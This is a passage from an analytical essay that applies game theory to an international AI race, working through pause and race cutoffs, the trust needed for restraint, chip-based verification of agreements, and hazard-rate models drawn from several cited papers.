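Losing is also worse in the running example than a safe loss is in this model. Setting v to 1.6 reproduces the example's values and raises the cutoffs to about 6.2% and 21.8%, although Roussel and colleagues only consider v up to 1. The 6.2% cutoff is close to the 5% to 7% that the RAND model gave for an agreement to go slowly.

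Now suppose that one state has a lead of 0.2, and with it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. With C at 9 and v back at 1, the cutoffs become:

| | Won't break a mutual pause above | Pauses even against a racer above |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.9% | 4.0% |
| Laggard | 6.8% | 23.5% |

Between 4.0% and 6.8%, the leader pauses whatever happens and the laggard races whatever happens. The payoffs at 5%, with a win worth 100 points, a safe loss 0 and catastrophe −900, are:

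| q = 5% | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 88.1, 11.9 | 45.3, 18.9 |
| **Leader races** | 48.5, −40.7 | 38.7, −33.7 |

Each cell lists the leader's payoff first. By racing, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% and gains 7 points, while the leader loses almost 43. The leader could therefore give the laggard more than 7 points to pause and still be much better off. It could do this by promising a share of the benefits. If a safe loss were worth 30 points instead of 0, the laggard's cutoff would fall to 4.8% and it would pause at 5%. But the laggard would have to believe the promise, and it might be hard to hold a state to it once that state owned the only superintelligence.

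### Risk and speed in one variable

In the probabilities above, g stays fixed while q changes. That isn't possible in Roussel and colleagues' model, because the safety level determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it brings. Changing the 15% to 30% doubles the danger and also raises g from 4.5 to about 20.

Strangely, the value of C above which a state pauses against a racing opponent can rise as racing gets riskier. With equal states, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner who takes everything, this cutoff is 5.2 if racing carries a 5% risk, 8.9 at 15%, and 21.3 at 30%. A government with a C of 9 would therefore pause against a racing opponent if the risk were 5% but keep racing if it were 30%.

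This makes sense if the safety level describes a choice, but not if it describes a belief. A state that skips more of its tests runs a greater risk and goes faster, and a rival finds it harder to let such a state go unopposed. A government doesn't get faster by concluding from new research that AI built in a race is twice as dangerous as it thought. The 15% figure comes from surveys of researchers' beliefs, but the model also uses it as the amount of safety a state decides to give up. Holding g fixed separates the two, though it requires an extra assumption about how much speed racing brings.

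### Which side is harder to restrain

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard is always harder to restrain. The model of a halt gives nearly the opposite answer. Suppose that the leader would win a two-way race 80% of the time, and that a misaligned AI built by the loser has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe (r = 0.5). With the running example's values, the cutoffs are:

| | q0 | q1 | q2 |
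|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sides | 1.5% | 10% | 17.4% |
| Leader | 4.8% | 10% | 26.4% |
| Laggard | none | 10% | 7.3% |

q1 is the same for everyone, since it doesn't depend on the chance of winning a two-way race. The other two cutoffs are higher for the leader. At a 3% risk, the leader is in a deadlock and expects about 25 points from a race, while the laggard is in a prisoner's dilemma and expects to lose 67. The laggard would be glad of a treaty, and the leader would have to be paid to sign one.

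When the chance of catastrophe is 8%, the leader races whatever the laggard does. The laggard then holds back, because it loses about 127 points by doing so and 130 by racing too. This is the reverse of subversion, in which the laggard races and the leader holds back.

The two models reach different conclusions because restraint means stopping in one and taking more care in the other. A leader that stops building gives up an 80% chance of the prize, but a leader that takes more care is still the favourite. A laggard gives up little by stopping, but it has almost no hope of winning a careful race. The leader is therefore the harder side to persuade to halt, and the laggard is the harder side to persuade to go slowly.

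A laggard that keeps racing doesn't necessarily add to the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms are at risk only when the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle, so a firm that is catching up adds no risk until it reaches the frontier. In the equilibrium where the firms restrain themselves, the one behind always races, and the leader may pause until its rival or safety research catches up. *Racing to the Precipice* and its successors treat the laggard's haste as dangerous because they assume that a laggard can win by cutting corners.

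Much therefore depends on how easily a laggard can overtake the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper on risky technology races, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) suggests that a leader may be able to pause for longer than its lead implies, because much of a follower's progress comes from copying, and a paused leader produces less to copy. In an illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up with a leader that has paused.

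States can also be wrong about who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's stock of long-range missiles in 1957, apparently hoping the United States would give up the race. But American officials believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961 they learned that the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

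A mistake like this matters more if both sides make it. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, two equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model could keep a mutual pause, because the risk is above their 3.9% cutoff. But if each believed its rival had an 88% chance of winning, both would use the laggard's cutoff of 6.8% and race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides weak evidence that falling behind makes people more reckless. In the experiment, 338 people played a race in pairs, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for this pattern after the data had failed to support their planned hypotheses, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of their full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113).

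## How much trust in the rival restraint requires

When the probability of catastrophe is above q1, the assurance cutoff, a side that is certain its rival will hold back does best to hold back too. But racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium until the probability passes q2. Governments are seldom certain what a rival is doing, so each side's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will hold back.

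### The confidence formula

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. A side that holds back expects pR + (1 − p)S, and a side that races expects pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is the better bet when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

R − T is the cost of needless suspicion, which a side pays if it races against a rival that would have held back. P − S is the cost of misplaced trust, which a side pays if it holds back while its rival races. Solving for p gives the confidence that a side needs:

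(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

The order of the payoffs is enough to identify the game, but the trust that restraint requires also depends on their size. A side that doesn't know what its rival will do has to weigh what it could lose by holding back against what it could lose by racing.

In the model of a halt, at a 12% probability of catastrophe, a side's payoff is −20 if it races alone (T), −90.4 if both race (P) and −160.8 if it halts alone (S). If the rival races, a side that halts is 70.4 points worse off than if it had raced. If the rival halts, a side that races is 20 points worse off than if it had halted. A side should therefore hold back only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will. At a 20% probability of catastrophe, the two losses are 64 and 100 points, and 39% confidence is enough. At 30%, the required confidence falls to 22%.

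P lies halfway between S and T in this model, so the bottom of the fraction is R − P, the amount each side loses when both race instead of holding back. The same is true of the RAND model of a slower contest, where R − P is the shared damage c. With the earlier numbers for that model, a country that wrongly trusts its rival loses 48 points, so it needs a confidence of 48/c. At a 20% risk, that is 48/180, or 27%. An agreement to go slower needs less trust than an agreement to stop, because a country that keeps its word while its rival cheats still has a 20% chance of coming first.

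The table gives the confidence needed under several assumptions. In the fourth column, r = 0.5, so the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe.

| Probability of catastrophe | Halt | Halt, L = 300 | Halt, r = 0.5 | Slower contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 78% | 90% | 52% | 44% |
| 15% | 58% | 77% | 16% | 36% |
| 20% | 39% | 62% | none | 27% |
| 30% | 22% | 41% | none | 18% |

In the model of a halt, how bad it is to lose doesn't affect q1, but it strongly affects how confident a side must be that its rival will stop. If the loser loses 300 points instead of 60, a side that puts the risk at 20% has to be 62% sure of its rival instead of 39%. If losing is as bad as catastrophe, that side has to be 80% sure. A government that dreads a rival's victory can agree that nobody should build superintelligence and still race, because it doubts that the rival will stop.

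### Why both sides may end up racing

If a side has no idea what its rival will do, it might put the chance of restraint at 50%. Holding back is then the better bet if needless suspicion costs more than misplaced trust, which in the model of a halt means that

q > (3W + L) / (3W + L + 2D)

In the running example, this threshold is 360/2,160, or about 16.7%. With L = 300, it is 25%.

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called this risk dominance. When two sides have the same payoffs, one equilibrium risk-dominates another if its choice is the better reply to a rival equally likely to make either choice. At catastrophe probabilities between 10% and 16.7%, mutual restraint gives both sides more than mutual racing, but mutual racing is risk-dominant. A cautious player may therefore race even though it knows both sides would prefer mutual restraint. Theorists disagree about which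 equilibrium players will reach in such cases. Harsanyi and Selten's own theory favoured the equilibrium that was better for everyone and used risk dominance only when there was none.

When one side is ahead, the two sides need different amounts of confidence in each other. Suppose the leader would win a two-way race 80% of the time and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. The leader then needs to be 51% sure that the laggard will hold back, while the laggard needs to be only 20% sure of the leader. Mutual restraint is still risk-dominant, because the test for unequal sides is whether the two figures add up to less than 100%, and these add up to 71%. But the leader has more to lose by trusting a laggard that cheats.

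Doubts about what a rival believes can push even two worried governments into a race. Suppose each government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival estimates the risk of catastrophe at 5%, a 40% chance that the estimate is 12%, and a 30% chance that it is 20%. All of them have the values of the running example. A government that estimates 5% races whatever its rival does. One that estimates 12% needs to be 78% sure that its rival will hold back, but it can be at most 70% sure, because there is a 30% chance that the rival's estimate is 5%. So it races too. One that estimates 20% needs to be only 39% sure, but it also races, because only a rival with the same estimate might hold back, and the chance of facing one is 30%.

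Two governments that both put the risk at 20% would therefore race each other and lose 164 points apiece. Suppose instead that the chance of facing a government that puts the risk at 5% were 20%, and the chance of facing one that puts it at 12% were 50%. Every government except those at 5% could then hold back. A government at 12% could be 80% sure that its rival would hold back, just above the 78% it needs. A small change in the number of unworried governments can decide whether the worried ones race.

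Promises may not settle these doubts. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, a side that plans to race expects a payoff of −100 if its rival holds back and −164 if its rival races. It does better if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint even though it plans to race.

### Arguments that trust is the main obstacle

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the most direct case for seeing the race as an assurance game. They argue that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved very quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains or attack the project before it finished. But the same speed would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and an AI that could defeat every army would be ruinous if it escaped control.

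Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, and 2 and 0 when only one side races. Their text implies that the lone racer gets the 2. Restraint is then the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is more than one-ninth (about 11%) likely to hold back too. But if the first number in each cell belongs to the row player, as is usual, their printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back. Restraint would then be best whatever the rival did, and no trust would be needed, so the two numbers are probably printed the wrong way round.

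Another of their examples requires far more trust. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it faces a 10% chance of ruin if it builds and a 20% chance if it waits. A state that cares only about survival therefore builds. Because it gains nothing from winning, it would hold back if it were sure its rival would too, however small the risk of losing control. But here it would need to be more than 90% sure of its rival, and it is only 80% sure.

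Katzke and Futerman would answer that the danger of a race is much greater than 10%, since it could also lead to a war between great powers or destroy democracy at home. If these dangers raised the total chance of ruin to 40%, the state would need to be 60% sure that its rival would hold back. They add that the necessary confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so inspectors need not be perfect. This holds if the loss from misplaced trust stays the same. In the running example at a 20% risk, raising L from 60 to 300 widens the gap from 164 points to 260, but it also raises the confidence needed from 39% to 62%, because a side that trusts a cheat would lose much more.

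Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the assurance game in steps, starting with payoffs that a supporter of racing might choose and revising them after each part of their argument. The last column gives the result of the confidence formula for each version.

| Version | R | T | P | S | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | even certainty is not enough |
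| Racing brings more catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | even certainty is not enough |
| The winner may not gain lasting dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not the particular numbers. The order is enough to show that the last version is an assurance game, but how much trust the game requires depends on the numbers. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the order would be the same, but a player would need to be 67% confident that the rival would show restraint.

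The last revision matters most because it turns a borderline case into an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend it by arguing that rivals who cooperate could develop safety techniques together, prevent misuse, set common rules for testing and lower the risk of war. Most of these benefits would require a working agreement. Two countries that held back without coordinating would be closer to the payoff of 3 in the row above, where restraint requires complete certainty.

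### Changing what the rival does

The formula treats p as fixed, but a side's own choice can change it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, so a race can begin because each side expected one. In July 2025, they thought no race to AGI had started, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many leading models openly. They also cite research that found no good evidence of China pursuing such a race.

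Suppose one side can hold back openly, and its rival would then hold back 60% of the time, compared with 20% if the side raced. At a 12% risk, holding back gives 0.4 × (−160.8), or about −64 points. Racing gives 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × (−90.4), or about −76. Holding back is better, although 60% is well short of the 78% in the table. This requires the rival to see the restraint and have time to respond, which might not happen if both sides worked in secret.

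Sabotage could also take the place of trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which states would sabotage or attack any project that came close to superintelligence. In the model, a rival whose project fails counts the same as a rival that holds back. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, a side with a 39% chance of stopping its rival should therefore hold back even if it is sure the rival will try to cheat. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival will hold back voluntarily, a 24% chance of stopping a rival that cheats is enough.

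This calculation leaves out the downsides of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large projects to become harder to hack, which could leave missile strikes as the only way to stop them. A country might also bomb a data centre because of a mistaken report about what was inside. They conclude that deterrence might buy time, but they are unsure whether it would make nuclear war more likely than a race would.

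If outsiders could fine any country that raced, whatever its rival did, then at a 20% risk of catastrophe each point of the fine would lower the confidence a country needs in its rival's restraint by about 0.6 of a percentage point. A fine of 64 points would make restraint the better choice however likely the rival was to race. But that fine would be worse than losing the race to a rival with a safe AI. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that no realistic commitment can change the order of the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

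Sharing the technology could be easier than punishing a state. Abraham and colleagues describe proposals for an international consortium whose members would get immediate access to the newest models. A member that cheated could lose that access, so membership would raise R and lower T. It would also raise S if the compliant members kept sharing models while the cheat worked alone.

### Aschenbrenner's argument that any agreement would break down

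Aschenbrenner thinks any agreement would end in "breakout", because each side would be tempted to race ahead and afraid that the other would do so first. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* shows that the temptation disappears above q1, but the fear remains. By the confidence formula, at 12%, a country that thinks there is a 25% chance its rival will break out should break out itself, even though neither country would gain by cheating a partner it trusted.

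Aschenbrenner also says that a government worried enough to want a treaty would understand how much military and economic power was at stake. In the terms used here, the events that raise q would also raise W and L. Suppose that a government puts the risk at 12% and has the values of the running example. A major advance in AI then convinces it that the risk is 20%, but also that winning and losing both matter twice as much. Its q1 rises from 10% to about 18%, and the confidence it needs in its rival rises from 78% to 86%, even though it fears AI more than before. If the same advance had convinced it that the risk was 30%, it would need to be only 46% sure.

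This is a good reason to doubt that alarm about AI will by itself produce cooperation. The result depends on whether a government's fear of losing control grows faster than its estimate of the prize. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the record of climate treaties is less convincing. A country that burns coal gains by polluting while others cut back because it bears only a small part of the harm, whereas a country that builds a misaligned superintelligence bears the harm in full.

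### How detection limits a cheat's chance of winning

How easy breakout is depends partly on how soon the other side notices. Aarne and Petrie study agreements that would rely on AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor, which could prove what the chip had computed or block forbidden uses. In their model, each of two powers either keeps the agreement or cheats in secret. If one discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the agreement and the two race without limits. The cheater has a head start and wins the race with probability P(W|D).

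As before, a kept agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. U(W) is the value of winning and P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%, the left side is 1.35 × P(W|D), so the agreement is stable if a cheater's chance of winning is below about 0.74. At a 5% risk, the limit is 0.70. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit at a 10% risk falls to 0.56.

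If P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), keeping the agreement is better than cheating, however likely the cheater is to win. When U(W) is 1.5, this threshold is 33%. At a 40% risk, even a player certain to win by cheating would have an expected utility of only 0.9, compared with 1 from keeping the agreement. As noted earlier, Aarne and Petrie mistakenly print the threshold as 1/U(W), which gives 67% in this case and makes agreements look less stable than they are.

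Detection has a similar effect on the running example. The q1 of 10% applies if a country that breaks a halt is sure to win. If its rival discovers the programme and starts its own in time to have a 20% chance of winning, q1 falls to 68/968, or about 7%. If the rival responds at once, the country that broke the halt gains no lead and begins a two-way race, so it expects P instead of T. The assurance cutoff then falls to the deadlock cutoff of 2.2%, and there is no prisoner's dilemma at any level of risk, because neither side would want to break a halt that both prefer to a race.

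Quick detection also protects a side that wrongly trusts its rival. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the confidence a side needs in its rival's restraint falls from 39% to 23% if a cheat's chance of winning is 80%, and to 8% if it is 60%. A long delay between building a powerful AI and being able to use it would also help, by giving the other side time to respond.

Aarne and Petrie's limit of 0.74 on a cheat's chance of winning applies only to a country that is sure its rival is complying. A less certain country also has to consider what happens if its rival cheats. With their numbers, mutual cheating is worth 0.675 to each side. If the first to cheat wins 70% of the time, a country that keeps the agreement while its rival cheats gets only 0.405. Restraint is then the better choice only if the country is at least 83% sure its rival will comply, even though 70% is within the limit. If the first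 to cheat wins 60% of the time, it needs to be only 42% sure. If the rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, restraint is the better choice only when a cheat's chance of winning is below about 62%.

Inspections can provide much of this confidence without being perfect. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one in every thousand new chips would have a 63% chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. If, before such a test, a country was 30% sure that its rival was holding back, a clean result should make it about 54% sure. In the running example, that is more than the 39% it needs at a 20% risk of catastrophe, but well short of what it needs at a 12% risk. A rival that had hidden its computers somewhere else would also pass the test.

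Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence would be easier to monitor than a ban on military AI, because building superintelligence would need enormous data centres that outsiders can observe. They concede this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far less computing power.

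The design of the agreement also matters. If the chips only report what they do, the other side can respond quickly to cheating, which Aarne and Petrie think would keep a cheat's chance of winning close to even. But both sides would still own large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, a sudden and very dangerous race could follow. That danger might discourage cheating. If the chips enforce the rules, cheating is harder, but a country that found a way round the controls would have a larger lead because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

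A country that is already ahead may not want to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might find an agreement worthwhile. But at their example values of 1.5 for winning and 10% for the risk of catastrophe, it would expect 1.08 from racing and only 1 from the agreement, so it would stay out. It would join if it put the risk above about 17%, or if the laggard made concessions that raised the value of the agreement above 1.08.

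An agreement also has to survive the discovery of violations. A secret data centre might add little to a cheat's chance of winning, but the country that finds it will wonder how many others it has missed. Its confidence in the rival could then fall below the level restraint requires, and it would start racing even though the violation was small. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country at fault could regain some trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections.

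## When the race unfolds over time

In the games so far, each side chooses once whether to race. In practice, companies and governments revise their plans every few months and can respond to what they see of a rival's actions. The danger also builds up over years. Both facts can change the cutoffs.

### Restraint under the threat of retaliation

Abraham and colleagues extend their model of a slower contest into a game of many rounds. In each round, each country chooses the baseline or the accelerated pace. AGI then arrives with a fixed probability a, and the game ends with the payoffs of the one-shot model. If AGI doesn't arrive, each country collects an interim return, such as the profit from today's AI, and they play again. The interim return is iR for each country when both keep to the baseline pace and iP for each when both accelerate. When only one accelerates, it gets iT and its rival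 gets iS.

If AGI has probability a of arriving in each round, the countries collect interim returns for an average of (1 − a)/a rounds before it arrives. That is 4 rounds if a is 20%, and 9 if a is 10%.

Suppose first that each country picks a pace at the start and keeps to it until the end. Neither gains by accelerating against a careful rival if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < ((1 − a)/a)(iR − iT)

The left side is the net gain from haste when AGI arrives, as in the one-shot game, and the right side is the loss from haste during the wait. With the earlier numbers, a 3% risk of catastrophe gives a net gain of 48 − 27 = 21, so the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a lone accelerator earns 3 points a round less than it would at the baseline pace, restraint is the better choice when the expected wait is longer than 7 rounds, or when a is below 12.5%.

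But a lone accelerator might earn more during the wait, because the country with the best models may sell the most. If iT is 3 points higher than iR and a is 10%, the wait adds 27 points to the temptation, and the assurance cutoff rises from 5.3% to 8.3%.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries react to each other. Both keep to the baseline pace until one of them accelerates, and from then on both accelerate for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. The threat is believable because accelerating is already the best reply to a rival that accelerates. Restraint holds if

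c + ((1 − a)/a)(iR − iP) > a(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (1 − a)(iT − iP)

The left side is what a country loses by starting a permanent race, and the right side is what it gains from one round's head start. The table gives the probability of catastrophe above which the threat of a permanent race is enough to deter racing. The third and fourth columns both set iT to 7 and iS to 0. The third sets iR to 4 and iP to 2, and the fourth sets iR to 2 and iP to 4.

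| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | No interim returns | Mutual restraint pays more during the wait | Mutual racing pays more during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 0.5% | any risk | 2.8% |
| 5% | 0.3% | any risk | 4.8% |

Without interim returns, the cutoff is the one-shot cutoff multiplied by a. A country that breaks the agreement has an advantage for only one round, and AGI probably won't arrive in that round. After that, its rival races too, and both face the added danger when AGI arrives. Retaliation can therefore sustain restraint at many of the catastrophe probabilities where the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma.

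Abraham and colleagues conclude that if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, cooperation is stable as long as iR is higher than iP. That condition matters because, as the last column shows, a long wait for AGI makes restraint harder if mutual racing earns more than mutual restraint in the meantime.

An agreement could raise iR by adding benefits to the careful path. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, since each side loses something by leaving it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too wide nor too narrow.

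### When both sides can see the end coming

Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of arrival, a, the same in every round, though they acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. At a 2% risk of catastrophe and with no interim returns, the threat of retaliation works only while a is below 37.5%. Suppose both countries know that a will pass that level in the tenth round and keep rising. They will race in the tenth round whatever happens earlier, so neither has anything to lose by accelerating in the ninth. Both therefore accelerate then, which removes the reason for restraint in the eighth round, and so on back to the first.

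If the countries are unsure when the critical round will come, the threat of retaliation may still keep them cooperating for a while. When the risk of catastrophe is above the one-shot cutoff of 5.3%, they don't need that threat, because neither would gain by breaking away from a careful rival even in the last round. A risk that high therefore supports restraint more dependably than retaliation does.

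The model assumes that accelerating changes who is likely to reach AGI first but not when AGI arrives, so mutual restraint gives safety researchers no extra time. It also assumes that a country accelerating for one round has no lead left in the next. If the country kept part of its lead, breaking the agreement would be worth more than the formula implies. Abraham and colleagues also stress that countries can retaliate only against violations they detect.

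### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan considers a race that has already started and asks when a side will deploy its AGI. In the earlier example, with a deployment cost of 10 and an 80% chance of alignment, a side deploys once the prize reaches 12.5, no matter how large the disaster would be.

Tan compares the trigger with the prize at which deployment is worth its risk. With a disaster that costs each side 900, a side that deploys breaks even when

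0.8 × prize − 0.2 × 900 − 10 = 0

which gives a prize of 237.5. Between 12.5 and 237.5 lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where each side rushes to deploy although it expects to lose by doing so. If the prize is 100, the side that deploys expects 80 − 180 − 10 = −110, and the side that follows expects −180. If the disaster costs 1,800, the break-even prize rises to 462.5 while the trigger stays at 12.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the region instead of deterring anyone.

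The suicide region is the assurance game as it looks to a side that is sure its rival will race. With a prize of 100 and a disaster of 900, deploying alone is worse than nobody deploying once the probability of catastrophe passes 9%, but leading is better than following until that probability passes 90%.

### What waiting buys

In Tan's model, time does make AI safer. The chance that the AI is aligned after τ years of safety research is

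1 − e^(−λτ)

where λ is the speed at which researchers learn. If λ is 0.1 a year, the chance is about 10% after one year, 63% after ten and 80% after sixteen.

Suppose the prize stays at 100. A developer with no rival would need 24 years of research to break even. With two developers, each does better to deploy just before the other plans to, because that wins the prize and adds almost no risk. Both reason this way, so the planned date moves earlier until leading is no better than following. That happens after about one year, when the AI has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe.

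The result depends on comparing the leader and the follower at the same date. A side that waits gets no benefit from further research, because its rival deploys at once with the same chance of alignment. If waiting delayed the rival too, the size of the disaster would matter again. At an 80% chance of alignment, a side that deploys expects −110, as above. A side does better by waiting if that delays the rival's deployment by at least 4.9 years, because the rival's risk of catastrophe then falls from 20% to about 12%. If the disaster is a loss of 9,000 instead of 900, a delay of about five months is enough.

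The assumption that a rival would deploy the next day is strong, since *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that a moderately hostile laggard may hold back unless it catches up. Tan also expects a leader to wait if inspectors can confirm that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. But he thinks this restraint would end when the rival got close, since a side that saw it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

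For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race. Such a "warning shot" would raise the trigger if it convinced both sides that alignment is less likely than they had thought, but not if it only convinced them that a catastrophe would be worse. If the chance of alignment fell from 80% to 40%, the trigger would double to 25, though this would make no difference to two sides competing for a prize of 100.

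### Making the first to deploy pay

Tan's main remedy is a cost that falls only on the side that deploys. Before deployment, the developer would put capital into a catastrophe bond or an escrow account held by an independent custodian. It would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The forfeiture has to happen at deployment because nobody could collect the money after an extinction.

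In Tan's formula, the trigger becomes

(deployment cost + (1 − chance of alignment) × liability) / chance of alignment

when the winner takes everything. With the earlier numbers, a liability of 350 raises the trigger from 12.5 to 100, which is enough to stop both sides deploying for a prize of 100. A liability of 900 raises it to the break-even prize of 237.5. Tan recommends twice the cost of the disaster to one side, or 1,800 here, because a planner who cared about both sides would count the ruin of both. The trigger is then 462.5. He says that this liability closes the suicide region, but by his own definition of the region half as much would do.

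The formula also doesn't match the proposed contract. It applies the liability only if the AI turns out to be misaligned, whereas under the contract the developer loses its money for deploying without a certificate, whatever happens afterwards. A guaranteed loss can be much smaller and deter just as much. At a 20% risk of misalignment, forfeiting 360 for sure is as strong a deterrent as a 20% chance of losing 1,800.

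Even so, no company or government could post collateral worth a large part of the value of the world. Tan accepts this and expects liability to work best for disasters that people survive, though he thinks a smaller deposit would still help. Two states would also have to find a custodian they both trusted with the money. Tan also suggests sharing the prize. In this example, each side would have to promise the loser about 49% of the gains for both to wait until deployment brought a joint benefit.

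### A yearly hazard is not a one-off probability

The cutoffs in the earlier models are probabilities that a race ends in catastrophe, however long it lasts. Models in which danger builds up over time use a hazard rate instead, which is the chance of catastrophe per year for as long as the danger continues. At a constant hazard, the chance of a catastrophe within a given time is

1 − e^(−hazard × years)

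A hazard of 2% a year gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over five years, 18% over ten and 50% over 35. If the race continued forever, catastrophe would be practically certain.

People who agree on a one-off probability can therefore disagree about the hazard. A 10% chance of catastrophe over a dangerous period of five years implies a hazard of about 2.1% a year, while the same 10% spread over twenty years implies about 0.5% a year. At a hazard of 2% a year, the cumulative probability of catastrophe would reach the running example's assurance cutoff of 10% after about 5.3 years.

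### Pacing the frontier

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Suppose a firm at full speed adds one unit of capability a year. Safety research advances at a constant rate g between 0 and 1 (this g is unrelated to the speed factor g in Roussel and colleagues' model). Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk losing all their future profits.

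A firm's profit grows by a proportion α for each unit of capability that it adds and shrinks by a smaller proportion β for each unit that its rival adds. If both race, profits grow at α − β a year. If both "pace the frontier", moving only as fast as safety research, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. Pacing therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) of growth a year and saves it the hazard. With a constant hazard, joint pacing is better than joint racing when

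hazard > (1 − g)(α − β)

If safety research moves at half speed (g = 0.5) and α − β is 4%, this cutoff is 2% a year. At a discount rate of 10%, pacing is worth 12.5 times a firm's current yearly profit. Racing is worth 14.3 times that profit if the hazard is 1% a year, but 11.1 times if it is 3%.

The higher cutoff is (1 − g)α. A leader whose rival always races can still avoid the hazard for a while by slowing to the speed of safety research. It then gives up growth from its own capability at a rate of (1 − g)α, but its rival's growth doesn't change. With α at 10% and β at 6%, the higher cutoff is 5% a year.

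| Hazard per year | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing only |
| 2% to 5% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% | Pacing only |

Fudenberg and Koh prove this for strategies that depend only on where the firms and safety research currently stand. Below 2%, the firms are in a deadlock, since both do better by racing. Between 2% and 5%, they are in something like an assurance game. In no region do they face a prisoner's dilemma, where both would do better by pacing but neither could be trusted to keep to it. A firm that breaks away is seen at once, and its rival can speed up before the first firm has built a lead. The prisoner's dilemma disappeared for the same reason when a country could respond immediately to a broken halt.

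One of their examples shows how both patterns can be equilibria. A firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival would then pace alongside it, slowing down leads to permanent safety. If the rival would go on racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 times the leader's current profit and racing is worth 0.3448 times, so the leader races.

Above 5%, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would rather slow down even if its rival didn't. But a pause doesn't remove the danger from capability that is already beyond what safety research can handle, so firms face the hazard until research catches up. At a discount rate of 10%, two equal firms do better to pause only if research will catch up within about 2.6 years when the hazard is 3%, or about 4.5 years when it is 4%. Firms that have let safety fall too far behind will keep racing,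 even if they would have kept capability in step with safety research had they started earlier.

### What moves the two cutoffs

Faster safety research favors pacing, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 2% and 5% to 0.8% and 2%. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh show that the reduction in racing's growth advantage matters more.

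With a constant hazard, patience makes no difference to the cutoffs, since the hazard and the lost growth both start on the first day. Patience matters if the hazard rises as capability moves further ahead of safety, because impatient firms care less about dangers that are years away. For this case, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as the rising one does. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each year of joint racing. The effective hazard is then 3.2% for firms with a 5% discount rate, so they can sustain pacing, but only 1.5% for firms with a 15% discount rate, so they race.

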